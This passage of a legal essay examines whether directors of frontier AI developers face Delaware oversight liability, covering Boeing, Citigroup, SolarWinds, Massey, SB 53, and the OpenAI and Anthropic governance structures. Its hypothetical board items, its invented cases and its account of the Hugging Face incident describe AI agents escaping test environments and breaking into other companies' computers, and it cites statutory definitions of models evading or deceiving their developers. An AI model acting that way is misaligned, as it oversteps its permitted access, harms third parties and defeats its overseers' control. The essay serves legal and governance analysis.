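The ruling may also carry more weight than most trial court decisions. Skadden's *Delaware court reaffirms deference to directors* (2026) notes that Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court when she returned to her old court to decide the case. Skadden adds that other states have been trying to lure companies away by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors.

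Law firms have drawn the lesson that detailed records help protect directors. Debevoise says it helped Boeing's directors that the board papers set out each risk along with its diagnosis, the person responsible and the response. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, recommend using detailed records to defend against oversight claims in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. The funds had obtained the company's papers to prove bad faith, and the directors used the same papers to disprove it. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says an oversight system that directors run in good faith and document properly remains a "bulwark" against liability. These firms advise boards, so they naturally focus on what protects directors. A paper that gives a diagnosis, an owner and a response proves that somebody was in charge of a problem,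 but not that the problem was shrinking.

It is hard to say whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer. They did not ensure that four missing bolts were put back before the blowout, but one accident doesn't show that they achieved nothing, and nobody knows how many others they prevented. The board did react faster than it had after the Lion Air crash, when the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months until the second crash. The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the blowout, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection thirteen days after the accident. But even in 2024 the FAA, not the board, grounded the aircraft, and no regulator can take AI models out of use with similar speed or experience.

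### The same tests at an AI developer

The directors of a hypothetical AI developer find the following items in their board papers over a year. The classifications are predictions, because no Delaware court has yet applied these tests to an AI developer.

| What managers tell the board | Likely flag | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Turnover on the safety team is 30%, and the backlog of tests is growing." | Yellow | This is a general staffing risk, like Boeing's inexperienced workforce. |
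| "We received four letters from regulators this quarter. Counsel is replying." | Yellow at most | The directors don't know what the letters are about. |
| "Staff signed off 9% of legally required safety tests without finishing them. The rate has not changed in two years. Retraining continues." | Yellow, but close to red | Managers are working on it, as Boeing's were on the false stamps. |
| "Agents left their test environment twice and broke into another company's computers. We have no fix. The head of security asks the board to halt the tests." | Red | The break-ins are probably illegal, and only the board's decision is missing. |
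| "Releasing now would break a testing law. Complying first would cost $300 million in sales, so we propose to comply next year." | Red | The directors would be choosing profit over a known legal duty, as at Regions Bank. |

Small changes in wording can move an item from one category to another. If the paper about regulators' letters had said that all four concerned agents escaping from tests, the directors could no longer plead ignorance of the subject. The item about unfinished tests would turn red if managers stopped working on the problem, or told the board that they could not solve it without delaying a release. A director who wants to know her legal position should ask what each warning is about, whether the figures are improving and by what date they should improve. Her questions make the company safer but increase her own risk of liability, because once managers have missed a deadline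 that the board set, she can no longer say that she thought the problem was under control.

The requirement that the warning resemble the harm could be the hardest for shareholders to meet after an AI disaster. Suppose the board ignores the request to halt the tests. The warning would resemble the harm if agents later broke into a hospital network and shut it down, but not if a terrorist used the same model to make a pathogen, even though both events might come from the same habit of rushing safety work.

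Whether a warning obliges the board to act depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the problem. Federal investigators had linked the door-plug accident to "systemic nonconformance", meaning that Boeing often failed to follow its own manufacturing procedures. On that description, the loose tools and debris were part of the same problem as the missing bolts. Zurn instead compared the specific failures and found them different. The worst outcomes from frontier AI have never happened, so the warnings a board receives may resemble them only loosely.

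A near miss is different, because it is a warning about a specific failure. The Lion Air crash gave Boeing's shareholders their stronger claim, and a smaller accident that kills no one can do the same. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is one example. If OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in the same way again, its directors could not plausibly say they had known of nothing similar. They would have to show what they had done about the first escape.

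## Whether AI danger counts as legal risk or business risk

Nearly all the oversight claims that Delaware judges have allowed to proceed involved a company accused of breaking the law. Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules, Boeing to aviation rules and Clovis to rules for drug trials. Legal risk is the danger that a company breaks the law, while business risk is the danger that a lawful decision turns out badly. Delaware judges have not held directors liable for failing to monitor business risk alone.

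Much of what worries people about frontier AI is lawful. For example, training a model that could help someone design a pathogen generally breaks no law. If judges treat that danger as business risk, the duty of oversight may barely cover it, regardless of how many people could die.

### Citigroup and SolarWinds

When American house prices fell, Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. In January 2008 it reported a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Shareholders sued the directors for ignoring the danger, but *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009) dismissed the oversight claim. Most of the warning signs the shareholders cited were public news, such as a columnist's warning about a housing bubble and the bankruptcies of several lenders. The board's audit and risk committee had met 23 times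 in two years.

William Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, reasoned that a bank earns its money by taking risks. A huge loss can follow from a bad decision or from a good decision and bad luck, and a judge can hardly tell which it was. He concluded that directors must have a system that alerts them to fraud and crime inside the company, but that judges should not decide afterwards how much lawful risk was too much. He applied the same standard to the committee's financial experts. By that reasoning, a professor of machine learning who joins an AI developer's board would not face a stricter test because of her training. He accepted, however, that a claim over business risk might succeed on some set of facts.

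SolarWinds is closer to an AI case. The company sold software for managing computer networks, and Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value. According to the complaint, the company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019. The full board never discussed cybersecurity between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 but never held the further discussion it had planned.

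Judge Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). He accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for SolarWinds. The federal securities regulator had issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosures, and the stock exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither was a binding law on how to protect a network. SolarWinds was also the victim of the crime, and Glasscock doubted that the board's actions were closely enough connected to an outsider's attack. The directors had also given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity, which he counted as at least a minimal reporting system.

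Glasscock could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable over business risk alone, but he did not need to decide the point. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in a single paragraph, for the reasons he had given, so the question is still open (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, 2023).

Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics suggests that AI could be the extreme case because the harm could be so large. The size of the harm probably won't be enough by itself, since Chandler wrote that even catastrophic losses are not evidence of misconduct. The definition of bad faith offers shareholders a better route. Under the precedent Glasscock applied, directors act in bad faith if they pursue a purpose other than the company's good, intend to break the law, or deliberately ignore a known duty to act. A claim can therefore succeed in principle without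 any illegality. Suppose directors release a model that they expect to ruin the company, because they want to be remembered as the first to build it. They would be disloyal even if the release were lawful. Few boards will be that reckless, and those that are will rarely record their motive in the minutes.

### Massey and the duty to obey the law

Directors have much less freedom when the dangerous conduct is illegal. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had fought safety regulators for years. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything but "run coal", including requests to build part of the ventilation system. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to willful safety violations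 over a fire that had killed two miners. To settle a shareholder suit, it also created a board committee that would report on safety every quarter. Regulators cited Massey for more violations in 2009 than in 2008.

The directors pointed to the committee's work and to figures showing that Massey's violation rate was about average for the industry. Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, thought the shareholders' claim would still survive a motion to dismiss, because the board seemed to have made only a show of oversight while managers kept breaking the law. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. The state allows companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it. Directors may lobby to change a law they dislike, but they must try in good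 faith to comply until it changes.

Directors may not weigh lawbreaking against profit the way they could weigh business risk in *Citigroup*. A board may not knowingly accept even a minor crime in return for a large profit, although it may accept a lawful 1% chance of disaster for the same profit.

*Massey* is weaker authority than its language suggests, because no court ever decided whether the company's directors had acted in bad faith. Strine declined to block the company's sale to a rival and said a trial might clear the directors. After the sale, a later judge dismissed the claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because shareholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf.

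### What California has turned into law

A statute can turn a business risk into a legal one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has done this for part of what frontier developers do since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

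SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
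- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

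Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it.

These duties fall on the company, but one provision explicitly mentions directors. A large developer must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report serious dangers anonymously within the company. It must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. At Blue Bell, no rule required managers to tell the board about listeria, but SB 53 comes close to imposing such a rule for AI. A director who has received a specific staff warning cannot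 later say that it never reached her. The quarterly updates would also help her defend against a claim that the board had no reporting system at all.

The requirement to comply with the framework probably matters most. Without it, a developer that broke its own framework would mainly be breaking a voluntary promise, not the law. Under *Massey*, a board that knowingly approves a violation of the law for profit breaches its duty of loyalty. The fine for each violation is small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, but directors still cannot approve a violation because an early release would earn more than the $1 million fine.

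SB 53's weakness is that it does not say how safe a model must be. Each developer chooses its own limits, whereas the government wrote the mine safety rules that Massey broke. A framework might promise that outside experts will test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, or it might promise only "appropriate safeguards". The second promise is much harder to breach, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer it. Choosing it reduces the directors' legal risk but deprives the public of a specific safety commitment.

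### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the revenue threshold as $500 million, the same as California's. In December, Hochul gave the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's limit is $1 million for every violation.

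A more important difference may be that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to replace vague promises with specific requirements, each of which would give Delaware directors another law to obey.

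The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how their boards should divide this work, but the safety and security chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice does. Signatories assign oversight of these risks to the "management body in its supervisory function", roughly the outside directors, or to another suitable independent body. A board committee can fill this role. Executives are responsible for managing the risks, and at least one executive who does not run research or product development supports and monitors that work. Internal or outside auditors tell the supervising body whether the arrangements are adequate.

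A Delaware judge would probably treat a breach of the AI Act as a breach of law. The Code is closer to the stock exchange's guide in *SolarWinds*, because developers can comply with the Act in other ways. A board that signs the Code and then ignores it would still look bad in court, because it would struggle to deny knowing what good oversight involved.

The federal government may undo some of this. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

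The effect of removing a state law would depend on what replaced it. If Congress passed a strict national standard, AI safety would stay a legal risk. If it only barred states from regulating, much of the danger would become a business risk again, and the directors' duty would shrink without any change in Delaware law.

### The Stanford argument about self-improving AI

The Stanford Law School essay on self-modifying systems is the most ambitious attempt to bring AI within the duty of oversight. It covers systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms behind their own intelligence, get better at making such changes each time, and do so with little human review. It concludes that boards of companies using these systems are already exposed to oversight claims. Each of the argument's several steps is open to objection.

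The essay first claims that companies are already building and deploying such systems. It relies partly on public statements by industry figures such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But an AI agent that checks and corrects its work does not count as such a system unless it also changes its own code or training, and a company can answer that people approve every important change. The essay accepts that only some deployments will meet its conditions, and a shareholder would need internal records to show whether her company's did.

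The essay next claims that controlling such a system is mission-critical for any company whose products depend on it. But the risk at Blue Bell was physical, and the essay concedes that judges have not automatically extended the mission-critical concept to software. *SolarWinds* is a bigger obstacle than this concession suggests, because Glasscock called cybersecurity mission-critical and still dismissed the suit.

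The essay then tries to show bad faith by arguing that companies choose to build systems nobody can monitor, because permanent logs and human approval are expensive and slow. But a deliberate choice is not necessarily a disloyal one, and deciding how much to spend on controls is the kind of decision that Chandler protected in *Citigroup*. An engineer may also have switched off the logs without the directors' knowledge. The essay answers much of this objection by narrowing its claim. It argues that the case for bad faith is strongest if advisers told the directors that specific design decisions would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without adequate controls.

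SB 53 supplies the missing law, at least for the largest developers. Their frameworks must address the risk that a model gets around its oversight, including during internal use. This requirement is the essay's best answer to *SolarWinds*, but the statute does not require permanent logs or human approval of each change. The federal government's AI risk framework, which the essay also uses, is voluntary. The essay also warns that failing to file a report under SB 53 does not automatically prove bad faith.

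The essay advises a company's chief lawyer to present control of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance and safety. Calling it compliance cannot create a law where none exists, but it can affect what the directors know. The essay observes that directors whose lawyers never told them about SB 53 have a governance problem, while directors who heard the advice and ignored it also have a bad-faith problem. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to tell the board less, contrary to the essay's advice.

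The Stanford essay acknowledges that no court has yet adopted its view. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Matera expects AI to change the evidence but not the legal standard. He argues that directors will have to show their good faith through records of how they checked and questioned AI systems, but that shareholders will still have to prove bad faith. Given that burden, the Stanford essay's argument is persuasive for a covered developer whose directors received a specific warning. It is much less persuasive for a logistics company whose scheduling software rewrites itself overnight, although the essay suggests that such a company might make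 a clearer test case.

### Three invented cases

A developer plans to train a model far larger than its last one. Six members of its safety team write to the board that they see a 5% chance of the model escaping the company's control. Neither the law nor the company's framework forbids the run. The directors question the team and the managers for two days, then approve the run.

Under *Citigroup*, these directors would almost certainly owe nothing, even if the model escaped. They informed themselves and made a lawful decision. SB 53 could require the company to send the state a summary of its own risk assessment, but it gives the state no power to stop the run. The directors' position would be weaker if they had refused to read the letter, because deliberately avoiding information is closer to bad faith. Even then, a judge following *SolarWinds* might ask what known duty they had ignored.

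**A release that breaches the published framework.** The framework promises that, before each release, outside experts will test whether the new model could help someone make biological weapons. A rival is about to launch a product, so managers propose to release the company's new model now and test it next month. The directors know about the promise and approve the proposal.

This is a knowing breach of SB 53 for profit, which is disloyal under *Massey*. A shareholder would still have to connect the breach to a loss. She could do so if terrorists used the model in a way the tests would probably have revealed, and the victims then won large damages from the company. She would have much more trouble if the tests would have found nothing.

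The directors had a lawful way to reach nearly the same result. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The company could drop its promise to run the tests, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk summary at release, and it could not mislead the public about whether it was following its framework. But the decision to release without the tests would again be a business decision.

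Suppose that during a hacking test, a developer's AI agents leave the test network, break into a medical supplier's computers, and copy files. A person who did this deliberately would be committing a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but nobody at the company intended it. The first time this happens, the directors can call it an accident caused by poor containment, which is carelessness at most.

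The company might not have to report the event under SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other likely ground for reporting requires that the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that simply found an open connection would not meet that definition.

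If the directors then let the same tests continue unchanged and another break-in followed, a prosecutor could argue that the company was knowingly running software that breaks into other people's computers. The directors also could not say, as the SolarWinds board could, that their company was the victim of a crime. The attack would have come from the company's own systems, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, and the board could have ordered the tests to stop.

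### The weakest duty for the least regulated hazard

SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it does not apply to a company that builds a specialized model from biological data alone to design new viruses for medical research. However dangerous the model is, the company's directors may owe no more than a basic reporting system and an honest decision. Delaware law would then require less of them than of an ice cream company's directors, who must have a way of hearing about listeria. Yet inspectors may catch what the ice cream company's board misses, while the biology company's board could be the only check on the danger.

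New technology makes this worse because it usually arrives before the law that governs it, so the directors' duty is weakest in the early years, when people know least about the danger. Tying the duty to existing law also gives directors a personal interest in keeping that law weak. Strine was right that a company may lobby against a law it dislikes, but a developer that defeats a safety bill avoids the cost of compliance and also protects its directors from future claims.

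A serious argument for the judges' approach is that a statute tells directors in advance what they must do, and a judge can apply it without guessing. If there were no statute, a judge would have to decide after a disaster whether a 1% or a 5% chance of it had been acceptable. Elected legislators are better placed to make that choice, and they can make it beforehand.

The argument is strong when a board has considered a danger and accepted it, but weak when the board has never discussed it. A judge can ask whether catastrophic AI risk ever appeared on the agenda without deciding how much of it is too much. Chandler's worry about hindsight hardly applies, because the omission could be seen in the minutes before the disaster. In *Marchand*, the court asked a similar question about food safety. Glasscock was reluctant to go further in *SolarWinds*, where he wrote that the lack of controls for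 one particular risk does not by itself show bad faith, especially when no law covers that risk. The Delaware Supreme Court could still require boards to have some way of hearing about lawful dangers that could destroy the company, while leaving them free to decide how to respond.

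## Whose interests the directors must protect

Directors owe the duty of oversight to their company, not to the people the company might hurt. After Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors over the company's losses. This distinction matters less for an ice cream maker, because poisoning customers is also among the worst things it can do to its own business. A frontier AI developer could do far more harm than the company is worth, and its shareholders would not bear the excess.

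### A good bet for shareholders and a bad one for everyone else

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, but there is a 1% chance that the model enables an attack that does $5 trillion of harm to the public. If that happened, the victims would sue and take everything the company has. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the remaining $4.5 trillion of harm would go uncompensated.

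| | Gain from release | Expected loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $10 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Outsiders | None | 1% of $4.5 trillion = $45 billion | −$45 billion |
| Society as a whole | $10 billion | 1% of $5 trillion = $50 billion | −$40 billion |

Shareholders gain from the release if the chance of disaster is below 2%, while society gains only if it is below 0.2%. The gap is wider for a smaller company. Shareholders of a $50 billion developer with the same model would gain from releasing it at any risk up to 20%.

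The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeded $40 billion, the release would be worthwhile for society too. The example also assumes that the victims could prove their case and collect damages, which would be hard if, say, nobody could establish which model the attackers had used. If the victims couldn't collect, the shareholders would risk even less than in the table.

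Even with a perfect reporting system, the board could understand all these figures and still approve the release in the company's interest. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that in an ordinary Delaware corporation, outsiders' interests count only as a means of increasing value for stockholders. Directors may therefore refuse the release because a scandal would hurt sales, but not solely because outsiders might die.

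But the law rarely forces such a board to go ahead. Directors could easily defend a refusal to risk the whole company for a gain of 2% of its value, and under the business judgment rule a court would defer to that decision. An ordinary board can therefore usually choose to protect the public, provided it gives a reason that concerns shareholders, but it has no duty to make that choice.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

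OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created in 2013. Under § 362 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The possible victims of an engineered pandemic fall into the second group, so the board has to consider the $45 billion in the table.

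The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and it protects them well if they get the balance wrong. Section 365(b) treats a director as having met her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, the requirement to consider the people affected by the company does not by itself create a duty to them. Under § 365(c), a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, so an exculpation clause can excuse her from paying damages. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, even though a director with a large holding would gain personally from the release.

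Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and § 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion when it filed to go public, and 2% of that is $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, a moderately rich shareholder who cares about safety could bring a suit that previously only its biggest investors could have brought. She would be unlikely to win damages, but an exculpation clause does not prevent a judge from ordering a company to stop.

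The first Delaware ruling applying these rules to a change of control came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Its board accepted a rescue deal from two lenders, which could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer. In an ordinary company, a judge would have asked whether the directors had sought the best price reasonably available. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that Judge Nathan Cook refused to apply that test because it is incompatible with a duty to balance three interests. He dismissed the suit under § 365(b). The shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors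 were uninformed about the other two interests.

The ruling gives real protection to a board that turns down money for the sake of safety. It also suggests that a shareholder suing a board that chose money over safety would do better to show that the directors never asked how many people a model might kill than to argue that they gave those people too little weight.

The duty of oversight still applies in full, and a suit to enforce it needs no minimum shareholding. The company's stated purpose may strengthen that duty, because a developer whose charter promises responsible AI would struggle to argue that catastrophic AI risk is peripheral to its business. Section 365(c) excuses a failure to balance interests, but probably not a deliberate refusal to monitor. A shareholder could still lose, as in the SolarWinds suit, if no binding law covered the danger.

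### OpenAI: a charity in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised version in return for a list of commitments.

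The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. It controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, not through the size of that stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell its main assets. The Foundation could give up the stock, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that would remove its right to appoint directors.

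The most unusual commitment is that the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. In the example above, the directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $10 billion and ask whether the release would make humanity better off. The answer would depend on what the model could do for people and how likely the disaster was.

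A determined board could still take profit into account by arguing that the mission needs revenue to pay for research, or that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. Both arguments can be made honestly, and both support almost any profitable release. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

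Even so, the rule is much stricter than § 365, which imposes a duty to balance and so lets directors give profit a great deal of weight. Under the rule, a director who knowingly put profit first in a safety decision would be breaking her company's charter, and she could not easily describe that as a poor attempt at balancing. But shareholders who had profited from the decision would have little reason to sue her, so enforcement would fall mainly to the Foundation and the attorneys general. California's agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court and can end only if both sides consent in writing.

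The Foundation is not well placed to police the company, because the two boards have largely the same members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment. The agreement required only two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board, and OpenAI met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the company's board put profit ahead of safety, the Foundation's main remedy would be to replace the company's directors, and most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, which may clarify those duties but does not remove the conflict between them.

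### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to have five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. They own a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors.

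Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, discloses a second center of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Shares sold to the public carry one vote each and together cannot outvote the founders while the special share exists. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes are generally split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock with votes only on limited matters.

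The trustees choose directors, but Popular AI notes that the filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. In the example, the trustees could not block the release themselves. They would have to rely on their elected directors to block it, or replace those directors. Anthropic's directors must also balance all three statutory interests, so a trust-elected director who opposed the release would have to weigh the $10 billion as well as the possible deaths.

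The trust's directors have not always held a majority on the board. One of the four resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. That they left it empty for months suggests either that they saw no conflict that needed the extra vote or that they were not very careful to protect their power.

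The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can also override the trust if they act together. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, and he thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Founders and employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, but most of them also own shares that would gain value from a profitable release.

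### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders also control the other large American developers, but without a public benefit duty or an outside body that appoints directors.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can choose most directors | Whose interests count in a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation | The Foundation's board | The mission only |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Shareholders, people affected and the stated benefit |
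| Alphabet | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The company and its shareholders |
| Meta | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg | The company and its shareholders |
| SpaceX | Ordinary Texas corporation | Elon Musk | The company and its shareholders |

These founders get their power from shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) puts Anthropic's founders in the same tradition. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who want a faster release, which helps if he is cautious. If he is reckless, the other directors can vote against him, but he can replace them. Google's first prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

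### Do the special structures bind?

Supporters can point out that these structures change who picks the directors, which probably matters more than the wording of the directors' duties. An investor angry about a delayed release cannot vote out a majority of the board at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic describes the arrangement on the first pages of its prospectus, so its investors know this when they buy shares. There is some evidence that the OpenAI Foundation uses its power, because the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

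Critics reply that legal independence means little if directors think like investors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that with so many directors on both of OpenAI's boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such interests could matter in court because § 365(b) protects only disinterested decisions, though they don't prove that anyone has decided a safety question for personal gain.

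Investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Both developers need enormous sums for computing, and a board that often delays models may find it harder to raise that money. Employees can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. OpenAI's directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they had to reinstate him within days after staff threatened to quit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, could lead both companies to reconsider their safeguards.

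The duties also apply to directors, who make only a few of a developer's safety decisions. A rule that directors must think only of the mission has no effect on decisions that never reach them. Not For Private Gain reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test causing it but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. It adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings.

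When a decision does reach the board, directors have little to measure it against. In the example, the decision depends on whether a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A board with no agreed limit can describe almost any decision as balanced or good for humanity.

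The structures therefore make it much safer for directors to be cautious but do little to ensure that they are. OpenAI has the stricter rule on safety, while Anthropic more fully separates the people who choose directors from the directors themselves. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone, and no law prevents it. OpenAI could fill most of the Foundation's seats with people who do not sit on the company's board, and Anthropic could write a mission-only rule for safety into its charter.

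### Stricter liability, on the model of banks

Banking has the same problem. Some banks are so large and connected that their failure damages the whole economy. Directors who maximize such a bank's share price will take too much risk, because most of the damage from a collapse falls on others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon proposed a different solution in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014).

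Armour and Gordon argue that directors who let a giant bank take careless risks fail their own shareholders as well as the public. Most investors hold shares in many companies, often through pension funds and index funds, so if a giant bank fails, they lose money on the bank and on their other investments. Armour and Gordon would therefore relax the business judgment rule for the directors and officers of these banks, so that careless risk-taking could make them liable.

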